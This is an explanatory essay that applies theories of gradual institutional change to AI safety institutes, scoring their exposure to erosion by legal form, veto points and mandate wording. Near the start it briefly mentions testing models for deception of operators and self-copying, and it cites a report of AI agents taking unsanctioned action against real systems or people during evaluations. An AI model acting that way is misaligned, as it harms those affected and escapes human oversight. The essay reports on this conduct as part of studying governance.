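# Veto points and interpretive discretion as predictors of how AI safety bodies erode

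## AI safety bodies and the four ways institutions change

AI safety bodies are public organisations that test advanced AI systems, research the risks those systems pose, or enforce rules about them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two within about a week of each other in autumn 2023, and roughly a dozen jurisdictions now have one. Most are small, and several have already changed their names, including the British, American and Canadian ones. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen sorted institutional change into four kinds and argued that how an institution is built affects which kind it is likely to undergo.

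### What the bodies do

AI safety bodies mainly evaluate AI models, using structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. The UK government's policy paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four things for the British institute to test. Evaluators would check whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, and whether it could harm society more broadly through bias or manipulation. They would also attack its safeguards to see if they held, and look for signs that it might escape human control, such as an ability to deceive its operators or copy itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the institute disclosed nineteen occasions, across ten evaluation runs, on which AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems or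 people.

The institutes also take on work besides testing. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, compared the British, American and Japanese institutes and found that all three did some mix of research, standards work and cooperation with industry and other governments, though the mix varied a good deal. Britain had committed around £100 million up to 2030 and hired dozens of researchers, while the American institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff. Japan's institute planned to use other institutes' evaluations and do no research and development of its own.

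These three bodies produce advice. The British institute's founding paper ruled out declaring any system "safe" and gave the institute no responsibility for release decisions. Reich (2025), who worked at the US institute in Washington from April 2024 to January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that staff there likewise kept having to explain that they were not a certification agency. They tested models before release with the companies' permission, under voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated in 2023. Reich thought the arrangement suited the companies rather well, because they could say they were not just evaluating themselves and could point to an outside check if something later went wrong.

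Few AI safety bodies can enforce their findings. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China, and found that eleven have a body that evaluates AI. Only one of these bodies, the European Union's AI Office, can act on its findings. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the general-purpose models that carry the greatest risks to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It also provides for supervision and fines if they fail to comply. Elsewhere, an institute can publish an alarming result but cannot require the developer to change the model.

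### How governments created them

These bodies differ more in their legal basis than in their daily work. In Britain, the prime minister announced the institute on 26 October 2023. A week later, the responsible minister described the step to a House of Lords committee as turning an existing taskforce into "a more permanent structure" (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Parliament passed no act to create it. The institute began as a unit of the science department and is now part of the Cabinet Office, according to the AI Security Institute's official page. It still depends on companies' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a November report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers of access to models among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

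The American institute was based indirectly on an executive order. President Biden's order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department a set of AI duties. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) then announced a new institute inside the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, to support those duties. Congress never authorised the institute or gave it a budget. Reich said the team had to live on "couch change" from elsewhere in the department, and that one of his own chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, because he was on loan from Stanford University.

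The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the EU's AI Office inside one of the Commission's directorates-general, roughly the equivalent of a ministry, and subjected it to that department's annual management plan. The preamble added that the Commission might revise the decision once the AI Act had become law. The rules that the Office helps to enforce, however, come from the Act, which is legislation.

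South Korea wrote its AI safety research institute into a statute, which CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) translates into English. The statute also contains a long list of other measures, many of them meant to help the industry. According to the OECD's *AI Basic Act* (2026), the National Assembly merged nineteen bills into the law and passed it in December 2024. It took effect in January 2026. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these state laws.

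Germany's AI safety institute is still provisional. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, and the government started it as a "virtual" institute that draws on staff at two existing agencies, one for cybersecurity and one for networks. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) note that its permanent legal structure and exact mandate remain open, and raise the possibility of a limited liability company owned by the federal government.

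A firmer legal basis does not bring more power. South Korea's institute has a statutory basis but, according to Schwab and colleagues, no enforcement powers. The EU's Office can take action against developers, but it was established only by a Commission decision, whose preamble left room for later revision. Assessing how exposed a body is therefore means looking separately at the act that created it and the wording that defines what it must or may do.

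### The four kinds of change

Mahoney and Thelen define an institution as a relatively lasting set of rules, norms or procedures that structures how people behave. For an AI safety body, that covers the founding act, the mandate and the working arrangements, including any agreements with companies about testing.

Mahoney and Thelen argued that earlier scholarship explained why institutions persist and why they suddenly collapse, but explained little of the gradual change in between. Much institutional change is of this kind. Britain's Labour Party, founded in 1900, had strong reasons to abolish the House of Lords, a chamber of hereditary aristocrats, and had several chances to do it. Instead, successive governments trimmed the chamber's powers, added members appointed for life and removed most of the hereditary ones. By the 2000s the Lords had become a significant defender of civil liberties,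 a change that no single reform explains.

Mahoney and Thelen ask four questions about each case to tell the kinds of gradual change apart. They took these categories of change from earlier work by Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck.

| | Displacement | Layering | Drift | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are old rules removed? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Are old rules neglected? | – | No | Yes | No |
| Does the effect or use of old rules change? | – | No | Yes | Yes |
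| Are new rules added? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The dashes stand where a question lapses, because rules that are gone can no longer suffer neglect.

In *displacement*, new rules replace old ones. This can happen overnight, as in a revolution, or slowly. Mahoney and Thelen's example of slow displacement is the spread of markets in China and Cuba, where a new economic system competed with state control and gained ground as more people defected to it. A new government could quickly displace an AI safety body's rules by revoking the order that established the body and issuing a different one.

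*Layering* keeps the old rules and adds new ones on top of or alongside them. For example, a school system might keep its neighbourhood schools but start to offer vouchers that parents can spend elsewhere. Pupils and money may gradually leave, making the local schools and the local taxes that pay for them harder to sustain. People who lack the power to remove a rule often use layering instead. A legislature could do this to a testing institute by adding a duty to promote the national AI industry.

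The table's third answer for layering, "no", looks odd because Mahoney and Thelen also write that the added rules change how the original ones shape behaviour. The "no" probably describes where the change starts. In layering, nobody neglects or reinterprets the old rule, and any change in its effect comes from the new rules added alongside it.

In *drift*, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because circumstances change. Japan's electoral districts are the standard example. As people moved to the cities, the governing Liberal Democratic Party declined to reallocate parliamentary seats to match. Districts that had lost people kept as many seats as before, which helped the party stay in power. An AI safety body could drift if its mandate relied on companies handing over new models for testing, the companies gradually stopped doing so, and nobody updated the mandate.

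*Conversion* also leaves the text unchanged, but people actively put it to a new purpose. The YMCA began with a mainly religious mission, and new leaders gradually turned it into a broad community organisation as society became more secular. A mandate to assess "risks from AI" could be redirected in much the same way, because a new director could decide that the most important risk is falling behind a rival country.

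Drift and conversion are hard to detect because both leave the founding text unchanged. Telling them apart requires evidence of whether officials did nothing as a gap opened between the text and circumstances, or exploited loose wording to redirect the body. Such records are often thin, and some cases will remain arguable.

### When change is erosion

None of the four terms implies that a change is good or bad. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, shows how much a body can gain from change. The clause of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that created it nearly failed in Congress, and the compromise that passed was extremely weak, more or less by design. Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on the political scientist Robert Lieberman, describe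 the result as one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. They use the case to show what enforcers can do with a rule and do not classify it, but by their four questions it counts as conversion. Less sympathetic officials could have used the same looseness in the law to weaken the commission.

The other kinds of change can also strengthen oversight. Displacement may replace a weak institute with a stronger one, and a legislature is layering when it gives a testing body the power to demand access to models.

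*Erosion* means the loss of a body's capacity to do the safety work its founders set it up to do, whether or not the body still exists. Capacity includes staff, money, access to models and any legal powers. An institute can keep its name and budget and still erode if its people spend their time on something else. A government can also close an institute without causing erosion, if a successor does the same work at least as well. Erosion can be unintended, because institutional change can be a by-product of struggles over other things.

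This definition uses an institute's founding design as the baseline. The British institute never had the power to block a release, so its lack of that power today is a limit of the original design. A name change alone is weak evidence of institutional change. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) treat the renaming of the British institute and the replacement of the American one as signs of a retreat from testing for catastrophic risks. Reich, speaking weeks after the British change, considered it little more than branding. Settling this disagreement requires evidence about the institutes' work.

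Besides classifying past cases, Mahoney and Thelen asked which features of an institution make it vulnerable to one strategy of change or another. They identified two conditions: how easily the institution's defenders can block change and how much room its rules leave for interpretation. A body's founding documents should contain evidence of both. One test is whether someone who read only the legal act and the mandate, on the day a government published them, could have said which kind of change threatened that body. AI safety bodies make this test demanding because the oldest is only three years old and gradual change often takes much longer to become visible.

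## Why veto power and discretion are said to determine the kind of change

Mahoney and Thelen's two conditions are the defenders' veto power and the discretion that rules leave in interpretation and enforcement. They list the most likely kind of change for each combination in a table.

| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto power | Layering | Drift |
| Weak veto power | Displacement | Conversion |

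They adapted this table from a 2005 chapter on the American welfare state by the political scientist Jacob Hacker. The entries describe tendencies. For example, strong veto power makes displacement unlikely, but a determined majority may still achieve it.

Veto power can come from a few very powerful actors or from many veto points, the stages in a decision at which someone can stop a proposal. It also depends on which institution is being changed. An independent central bank may be able to block changes to the financial system but not to welfare. Counting the veto points in a country's constitution is therefore only a first step, because an AI institute also needs defenders who control some of those points and care what happens to it.

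Discretion depends more on the rules themselves. Governments often pay unemployment benefits only to people who are "actively seeking work", and somebody has to decide whether two applications a month are enough. Mahoney and Thelen think that every rule leaves some discretion. Drafters cannot foresee every situation, and the people who apply a rule often did not write it. Rules also rest on unwritten shared assumptions, which can shift over time.

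### How the four predictions follow

The simplest case is a weakly defended institution with precise rules. Its opponents gain little by trying to reinterpret the rules, because the text leaves no room for other readings. But they can gather enough support to remove the rules, and the defenders cannot stop them, so displacement is likely.

When the defenders are still weak but the rules are vague, Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion. Opponents could replace the rules here too, but reinterpreting the existing text is easier than an open fight. The institution's supporters may also tolerate a new reading as long as nobody attacks the institution outright. This is probably the least secure of the four predictions, because it depends on opponents preferring the easier route. A new government that wants a visible break with its predecessor might prefer to replace the rules openly.

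When defenders are strong and the rules are precise, opponents can neither repeal the rules nor reinterpret them, but they may still be able to add to them. Social Democrats across Europe stopped conservatives from dismantling public pension schemes, but could not stop them from adding voluntary supplementary pensions alongside the public ones, in the hope that the balance would gradually shift. Mahoney and Thelen claim only that defenders who can block a repeal cannot *necessarily* block an addition, even though both usually need a vote. One likely reason is that an addition takes nothing away from current beneficiaries, which makes it harder to rally them against it.

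According to the table, strong defenders and vague rules lead to drift. The reasoning starts from the fact that a veto can block a law but cannot pass one. Suppose a law needs the approval of two chambers, and a testing institute's supporters control one while its opponents control the other. If the opponents propose to abolish the institute, the supporters vote the proposal down. Then the technology changes, and the institute needs new powers to examine the latest models. Its supporters have to pass a law to provide them, and the opponents vote it down. The founding act stays in force, but the institute becomes less and less able to do its job.

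The supporters' veto did not help them secure the update because a veto can only stop a proposal, and nobody had proposed the change in technology. Opponents can block an update at every stage where supporters could have blocked a repeal. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of monarchies, which gradually became relics as parliaments grew stronger and royal power repeatedly failed to defend the old ways.

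This explains why strong veto power does not prevent drift, but not why drift should need high discretion or why opponents facing vague rules would not convert the institution instead. Mahoney and Thelen's answers to both questions are open to dispute. They argue that drift can occur when a gap opens between rules and their enforcement, which is less likely if the rules leave little discretion. They also argue that strong defenders can block new ways of applying the rules as well as changes to the text.

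### The people who bring change about

Veto power and discretion do not change an institution by themselves, so Mahoney and Thelen place four types of "change agent" between these conditions and the outcome. The types differ in whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they follow its rules. They are roles, so one person can be a different type in different disputes.

*Insurrectionaries* want to remove the institution and mobilise against it openly. They can appear anywhere but do best where defenders are weak and rules are precise. They aim for rapid displacement, and when it is slow, it is usually because they are too weak to speed it up.

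*Subversives* also want the institution gone, but they follow its rules and hide their aims. They have little alternative when the institution has strong defenders and precise rules. They promote new rules at the edges of the old ones, which produces layering. The political scientist Tulia Falleti found this pattern in Brazil, where advocates of locally run health care entered the centralised system under the dictatorship and built a different one alongside and within it. The results became fully visible only when Brazil returned to democracy.

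*Parasitic symbionts* want the institution to survive because they live off it, but they undermine its purpose. They thrive where strong vetoes keep the official rules in place and loose enforcement lets them get away with abuses. Ato Onoma describes how con men in Kenya exploited people's trust in land titles by selling them fake documents. Politicians neglected the problem and adopted similar methods, offering to protect people's property in exchange for political support. The fraud gradually destroyed the public trust it relied on, and by 2004 title registration had fallen into disrepute. Mahoney and Thelen also describe a benign type of symbiont, who breaks the letter of a rule to serve its purpose. This type usually strengthens an institution.

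*Opportunists* have no firm view on whether the institution should survive, and use whatever possibilities it offers. They do best when the institution's defenders are weak and its rules are vague, and the result is conversion. In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed laws to strengthen trade unions in the workplace. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to develop company-level forms of representation that competed with the unions, and collective bargaining weakened.

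The four types help check an explanation after the event. If an institution drifted as Mahoney and Thelen describe, there should be people who benefited from keeping the rules while ignoring their purpose. The types are less useful for forecasting, since a founding act doesn't show who will turn out to be an opportunist. Analysts also risk circular reasoning if they call someone a subversive only because layering took place.

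### An earlier table with different answers

Hacker (2004) published a version of the table in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, a year before the chapter that Mahoney and Thelen adapted. He wanted to explain why Americans had less protection against economic risks than in the 1970s, even though most social programmes had survived attempts to cut them. In his model, people who want to change a policy consider how easily they could achieve their aims within it and how hard it would be to replace.

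This resembles Mahoney and Thelen's reasoning, but Hacker's answers differ from theirs in all four combinations.

| Conditions | Mahoney and Thelen | Hacker |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto power, low discretion | Layering | Drift |
| Strong veto power, high discretion | Drift | Conversion |
| Weak veto power, low discretion | Displacement | Layering |
| Weak veto power, high discretion | Conversion | Formal revision, replacement or elimination |

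The rows match only approximately. Hacker's measure of how easily people can convert a policy includes both the discretion in its rules and the strength of its supporters. Mahoney and Thelen count the strength of supporters under veto power instead. This difference can move some cases from one row to another, but it does not remove the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement is about whether vetoes can block conversion, in which officials apply old rules in new ways, as well as changes to the text. Mahoney and Thelen think that strong defenders of the rules can block it. Hacker expects vetoes to encourage conversion, because people turn to it when they cannot change the text. His example is US tax breaks for workplace pensions and health insurance. The tax law gives employers so much freedom over what they offer, and to whom, that they could restructure these benefits without a vote in Congress.

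One of Mahoney and Thelen's own examples of conversion supports Hacker. A single line of the US Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Reformers used it to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, and since the 1990s the Supreme Court has used it to limit what Congress may do. The Constitution is extremely hard to amend, but these strong vetoes over the text evidently did not prevent repeated changes in its meaning.

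The two tables also differ on whether drift needs discretion. Hacker expects drift where a policy is both hard to change and hard to bend. In 1974, Congress passed a law on employee benefits with a little-noticed clause that exempted health plans from state regulation if employers financed them directly. Companies rushed to set up such plans, and the clause then frustrated states' efforts to help the growing number of people without insurance. Employers didn't need a vague rule and only had to prevent Congress from revising the clause. Japan's outdated electoral districts, Mahoney and Thelen's standard case of drift, didn't depend on a vague rule either, because a fixed number of seats leaves almost nothing to interpret.

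For a well-defended AI safety body with a vague mandate, Mahoney and Thelen's table points to drift and Hacker's to conversion. Someone who expects drift will watch for missing updates, such as powers that have not been extended to the latest models, while someone who expects conversion will pay more attention to appointments and new priorities.

### Workplace safety enforcement

Mahoney and Thelen illustrate drift with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which enforces workplace safety law. Safety outcomes have varied enormously between presidents, depending on how vigorously the agency enforced the same laws. Mahoney and Thelen note a similar pattern in union organising, which depends on whom the president appoints to lead the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that interprets and enforces US labour law.

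When an agency enforces a law less vigorously under a new president, the change is closer to conversion than to drift. Mahoney and Thelen define drift as the result of a shift in external conditions, and factories need not have changed between one president and the next. The people in charge changed, and they used the discretion in the law to enforce it differently. There is still a case for calling the change drift, because Mahoney and Thelen treat neglect as the feature that separates drift from conversion, and weaker enforcement is a form of neglect. An agency that only does less has also not clearly acquired a new purpose.

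Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, later revised the definitions of both terms. In their definition, drift occurs when people deliberately hold rules in place while the context shifts. Their example is the US minimum wage, which does not rise automatically with inflation. Its value falls unless Congress passes a new law, so opponents of a higher wage only need to prevent one. Conversion occurs when political actors redirect an institution to purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade". Corporations then persuaded federal courts that the same words applied to union organising.

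By these definitions, the workplace safety case is not drift, because the change did not come from the context. It counts as conversion if the new officials redirected the agency towards another aim, such as sparing employers the cost of compliance. If they merely neglected their work, neither term fits well. Conversion still seems to describe the swings between presidents better, because appointed officials can reverse a decision when a new administration takes office, while a slow change in circumstances would not reverse on that schedule. This somewhat supports Hacker's earlier table, since American lawmaking has many veto points and the agency has wide discretion.

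Hacker and colleagues also gave a different account of when drift occurs, in which it depends on how sensitive a rule's effects are to its context, whether the rule's design encourages updating, and how easily people can block an update. They do not include discretion among these factors. The veto also plays a different part in their account, because the people who use it want the rule to lose its effect. Mahoney and Thelen's phrase "defenders of the status quo" makes this hard to see, since someone can defend a rule's text in order to defeat its purpose.

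The revised conditions are fairly easy to apply to AI legislation. Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing power. Its effects are sensitive to context, because developers may learn to build equally dangerous models with less. Updating the threshold is easy if the law lets a regulator change it, but if only the legislature can, anyone able to delay a bill can let the law drift, however precise its wording.

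The new definition does make drift harder to demonstrate. In his 2004 article, Hacker allowed that drift might be entirely inadvertent, with nobody noticing the gap between a policy and the conditions around it. If drift has to be deliberate, researchers must find evidence that someone blocked an update or chose not to pursue one. That evidence may not exist for a small technical institute whose mandate simply went out of date.

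### Objections and replies

The four kinds of change are hard to tell apart in real cases. Rocco and Thurston (2013), in *From metaphors to measures*, argued that conceptual work had not produced clear indicators for distinguishing drift, conversion and layering. They thought researchers could solve this measurement problem, so they proposed observable indicators for several kinds of change and checked them against existing studies of political economy. Better indicators would help, but they cannot settle a case like workplace safety, where the definitions themselves support different labels. A prediction cannot fail if the forecaster chooses the label afterwards, so an analyst should decide in advance what evidence would count as drift and what as conversion.

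Another objection is that the table has no place for institutions that stay the same. Capoccia (2016), in *When do institutions "bite"?*, argues that theories of gradual change make institutions look too easy to reshape. He thinks veto power and discretion are only part of what drives change, and identifies two things that can hold it back.

Using the same categories consistently across many connected laws can limit interpretive discretion. West Germany's postwar constitution distinguished legitimate politics from activities that threaten the "liberal-democratic fundamental order". Statutes, court decisions and the government offices that monitor extremism all repeated this distinction. Its interpretation has remained fairly stable for decades despite heated controversy, even though the phrase seems to leave judges and officials plenty of discretion. Capoccia argues that judges and officials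 hesitate to depart from categories the public takes for granted because they care about their reputations. AI safety bodies probably have little of this protection so far, since most are only a few years old and few courts have had reason to interpret their mandates.

The other is control over the timing of reform. The public may demand change after a scandal, but its interest usually fades, and people in power can wait until it does. French governments responded to several scandals over executive pay in the 2000s by passing the issue to industry committees, and companies avoided any substantial binding limits. In the Netherlands in the mid-1990s, the government wanted to reduce the protection that company law gave to large shareholders. After two years of negotiation with managers' associations, it reached a compromise close to the industry's position. By then the press had lost interest,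 and lobbyists stopped even the compromise from becoming law.

Mahoney and Thelen describe stability as something an institution's supporters have to work for by continually renewing political support, but their table does not show when this work will succeed. If an AI safety body shows no significant change after several years, the theory may have failed, or too little time may have passed.

The table also covers little of what defenders do. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four types of people who cause change but treat defenders mainly as a level of veto power. Mandelkern and Koreh (2016), in *Continuity Agents, Institutionally-Embedded Political Conflicts, and the Contingent Evolvement of Gradual Change*, studied two welfare reforms that Israel's finance ministry introduced gradually. Defenders of the existing arrangements resisted by building coalitions and using the institutions available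 to them. One reform stalled, and the other was completely reversed. Mahoney and Thelen could reply that strong veto power already covers such resistance, but people who hold a veto don't always use it. Even when a legal text gives a parliamentary committee the power to stop a change, its members may decide that the fight is not worth having.

The two predictors can change. Hacker noted that successful drift, conversion or layering may weaken a policy's supporters, making the policy easier to convert or abolish later. Elections can also change veto power. In the 1980s and 1990s, American conservatives mostly relied on blocking updates to social programmes. When they gained more power, after Ronald Reagan's election and again after Republicans won control of Congress, they turned to layering and created tax breaks for private accounts that competed with public programmes. The theory can accommodate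 such changes if analysts rescore an institution whenever conditions change, since a forecast based only on the founding text becomes less reliable with each election and amendment.

Finally, the table does not predict how fast or how far an institution will change. Displacement can take a day or several decades, and an added rule may be trivial or undermine everything around it. Hall (2009), in *Historical Institutionalism in Rationalist and Sociological Perspective*, discusses several influences on the pace and direction of change. People who dislike an institution may still keep it if they cannot predict how they would fare under a new one. Seeing a similar arrangement work elsewhere makes them more confident. Reformers also need to be able to organise, which depends partly on the organisations that earlier reforms left behind.

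Coalitions may explain why change sometimes speeds up suddenly. Mahoney and Thelen note that opportunists tend to join insurrectionaries once change looks likely or inevitable, as happened when communist governments fell in eastern Europe. An institution can therefore look safe until shortly before it collapses. The depth of change is even harder to predict, because scholars disagree about when small adjustments amount to a transformation. Analysts of AI safety bodies have to measure erosion separately from the kind of change, since a body that drifts may lose more or less of its capacity for safety work than one that undergoes conversion.

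### What reviews of the research found

Mahoney and Thelen presented their argument as a set of propositions for others to test. In *A short history of studying incremental institutional change*, Van Der Heijden (2010) asked whether their book offered any new explanations. He found that it gave clearer definitions than Thelen's earlier work and discussed what causes institutions to change.

Later evidence was less favourable. *Studying Incremental Institutional Change* (van der Heijden and Kuhlmann, 2017) systematically reviewed the peer-reviewed empirical studies that had applied the theory between 2005 and 2015. It found considerable quantitative support for the long-standing criticisms that the theory's concepts were unclear, its model of how people act was too static and it had little analytical power. It also found that researchers tried to repair the theory by stretching its concepts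 or inventing new ones, which made the problem worse.

*Assessing policy knowledge*, a separate review by van der Heijden and Kuhlmann, examines how researchers generate knowledge about policy change under three dominant approaches, including the study of incremental change. A study can apply the theory's four labels without testing whether veto power and discretion predict which one fits.

A proper test would score veto power and discretion without looking at the outcome, then check which kind of change followed. It would also include institutions that did not change. Single-case studies rarely do this, because researchers tend to choose a case after something interesting has happened to it. These studies can show that a mechanism is plausible, as those of Kenya and Brazil do, but not how often the table's predictions are correct.

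## How to score a body from its legal form and mandate

Scoring a body before its fate is known means working from documents. The founding act shows who can abolish the body, and the rules on budgets and appointments show who can weaken it without abolishing it. The mandate shows how far officials can reinterpret its purpose. Most of this is easy to look up, but it is hard to judge whether the people who could block a change would want to.

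### Whose agreement a change needs

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber, and party politics creates others, such as coalition partners. In his account, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart.

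Tsebelis explained that counting veto players can mislead, because a player who wants the same thing as another adds no obstacle. For example, when one disciplined party controls both chambers and the presidency, their three formal vetoes work like one.

The first step in scoring an AI safety body is to establish who must consent to amending or repealing its founding act, or to closing the body without changing the act. The table ranks the usual legal forms from weakest protection to strongest.

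| Legal form | Who can end the body or rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of a minister or department | The minister, or whoever holds the post next | The UK institute; the US center |
| Executive order | The president alone | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| European Commission decision | The Commission, deciding collectively | The EU's AI Office |
| Statute that permits a body | The minister can close the body; only the legislature can withdraw the permission | Probably South Korea's institute |
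| Statute that requires a body | The legislature, often with a president or second chamber | The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission |
| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the member states' governments, on a proposal from the Commission | The rules in the AI Act |

The ranking is rough, and the bottom two rows vary by country. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally repeal any act, since the Lords can only delay most bills for about a year. In the United States, a repeal must pass both chambers and be signed by the president, or win two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

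Funding and appointments need separate assessment, because a law may require an institute to exist without requiring anyone to staff it properly. Annual budgets leave a body especially exposed, since its defenders have to win a vote every year and cannot rely on a veto. Multi-year funding or fee income reduces this exposure. For appointments, the useful facts are who picks the director, who must confirm the choice, and what the grounds are for early dismissal.

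Recorded votes, committee reports and earlier budget fights are better evidence of whether the veto holders care about the body than the founding act, which will not show it. A committee chair who has already restored the institute's funding once is a defender with a veto, but one who has only praised AI safety in a speech may not be. Without evidence either way, it seems prudent to score support as weak, because defending a small technical office takes political effort and wins few votes.

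### How tightly the mandate is worded

Scoring discretion naturally starts with the verbs in the legal text. "The institute shall test every covered model before release" creates a duty, while "the institute may test models" lets a new director stop testing without breaking any rule. Some verbs fall in between, as in the provision of South Korea's AI Basic Act that companies "shall endeavor" to assess the effects of high-impact AI on fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* interprets this to mean that the assessments are not mandatory, although government agencies are to favour products that have undergone one.

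Numerical triggers leave less room for interpretation than descriptive ones. Officials can argue for years about whether a model is "dangerous", but much less about whether its training used more than a stated number of computing operations. Who sets the number also matters. The South Korean act leaves its computing threshold to a presidential decree, so although company lawyers have little to interpret, the government can change the threshold without the National Assembly's approval.

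The nouns in a mandate also leave room for interpretation. "Safety" can cover biased hiring software, help with building weapons and systems that escape human control. "Security" could cover the last two but not the first, or it could lead an institute to focus on foreign rivals' models. Definitions narrow such words, and closed lists narrow them further, but drafters often end a list with an open-ended item. CSET's translation of the South Korean act lists ten areas in which an AI system can count as "high-impact", from drinking water to student assessment. An eleventh item covers any other area specified by decree that has a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights.

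Deadlines matter because they make neglect visible. If an institute must publish its findings within ninety days, outsiders can show from day ninety-one that it is late. Without a deadline, officials can describe almost any delay as work in progress, and a researcher will struggle to say when slow work became drift.

### Two published measures

In *Deliberate Discretion?* (2002), the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan tried to measure discretion by the length of statutes rather than by one reader's impression of the wording. They reasoned that legislators who want to control how officials carry out a policy write more detailed instructions, so the longer of two laws on the same subject should leave officials less discretion.

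In *Significance, Contents, and Limitations of the Korean Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence*, Yang (2025) counted 43 articles and 13 pages in the South Korean act, against 113 articles, 13 annexes and 144 pages in the EU's AI Act. On this measure the South Korean government has far more discretion, which fits Yang's observation that the act leaves much of the detail to decrees and guidelines. Yang warned that page counts cannot replace reading the laws. The comparison is also rough because the two laws are in different languages and differ somewhat in scope.

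A law can also be long because it grants many powers. Bolton and Thrower (2015) similarly argue that measures based on page length focus on constraints and may miss how much authority the legislature delegated.

David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran tried to capture both in *Delegating Powers* (1999), a study of major American laws since the Second World War. Their index has two ingredients. The delegation ratio is the share of a law's provisions that give authority to the executive. The constraint ratio is the share of fourteen kinds of constraint that appear in the law, among them time limits, spending limits, reporting requirements and public hearings. They then calculate:

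discretion = delegation ratio − (delegation ratio × constraint ratio)

A hypothetical law on AI testing has 20 provisions, 10 of which delegate authority, and includes 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint. The delegation ratio is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, and the constraint ratio is 7 ÷ 14 = 0.5. Discretion is therefore 0.5 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same law would score 0.5 with no constraints and 0 with all 14.

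The formula multiplies the two ratios because constraints can only reduce authority that the legislature has delegated. If it only subtracted one ratio from the other, the invented law would score zero, as though its ten delegations gave officials no freedom. A law with few delegations and many constraints would have a negative score.

The index weights all delegating provisions equally, which is a serious weakness for short mandates. Suppose a second law has 20 provisions, and the only one that delegates lets a director "take any measure necessary for AI safety". If the law sets no constraints on the director, it scores 0.05, a fifth of the first law's score, although the director could do almost anything.

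The constraints have the same problem, because a duty to send Congress a yearly report counts as much as a spending limit. Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, argues that researchers should not take the validity of the constraint ratio for granted and notes that some have moved away from it. Gastinger and Heldt, for example, separated constraints on a whole act of delegation from those tied to one power. Bolton and Thrower write that Epstein and O'Halloran covered only a small subset of legislation and overlooked key aspects of the laws they included.

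Both measures work best for comparing many laws on similar subjects, where errors may partly cancel out. For a single institute whose mandate fits on a page, reading the verbs, triggers, definitions and deadlines is probably more informative. The index is still a useful check, because calculating it requires looking for delegations and constraints separately.

### How American courts move both scores

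Courts can change the effect of a founding text without changing its wording. Two recent US Supreme Court decisions did this, one for discretion and the other for veto power.

The first was *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a dispute over whether fishing companies had to pay for the government observers on their boats. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, judges had accepted any reasonable interpretation an agency gave of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. They may consider the agency's view but need not follow it. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for instance by letting it set "reasonable" limits.

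Scoring an American law now requires separating vague words from explicit grants of authority. If a statute regulates "dangerous models" without saying who decides which models qualify, a court will decide what "dangerous" means, whereas the director keeps much of the choice if the statute regulates "models that the director determines to be dangerous". Before 2024, the two wordings gave an agency roughly similar discretion.

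The ruling leaves vague laws vague but gives judges much of the work of interpreting them. It should make conversion from inside an agency harder, because a new administration cannot simply adopt another reading of a law once a court has settled its meaning. Conversion through lawsuits may become easier, because companies can ask a judge for a reading that the agency rejects. The ruling affects the US center much less than it would affect a regulator. The center tests models by agreement with developers, so its choice of priorities gives nobody much to sue over.

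*Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) concerned a president's power to dismiss appointees. The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer law, and since 1914 federal law had allowed a president to dismiss its members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), President Trump fired Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without citing any of these grounds. The administration told her only that her service was inconsistent with its priorities. A lower court found the dismissal unlawful, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld such protections.

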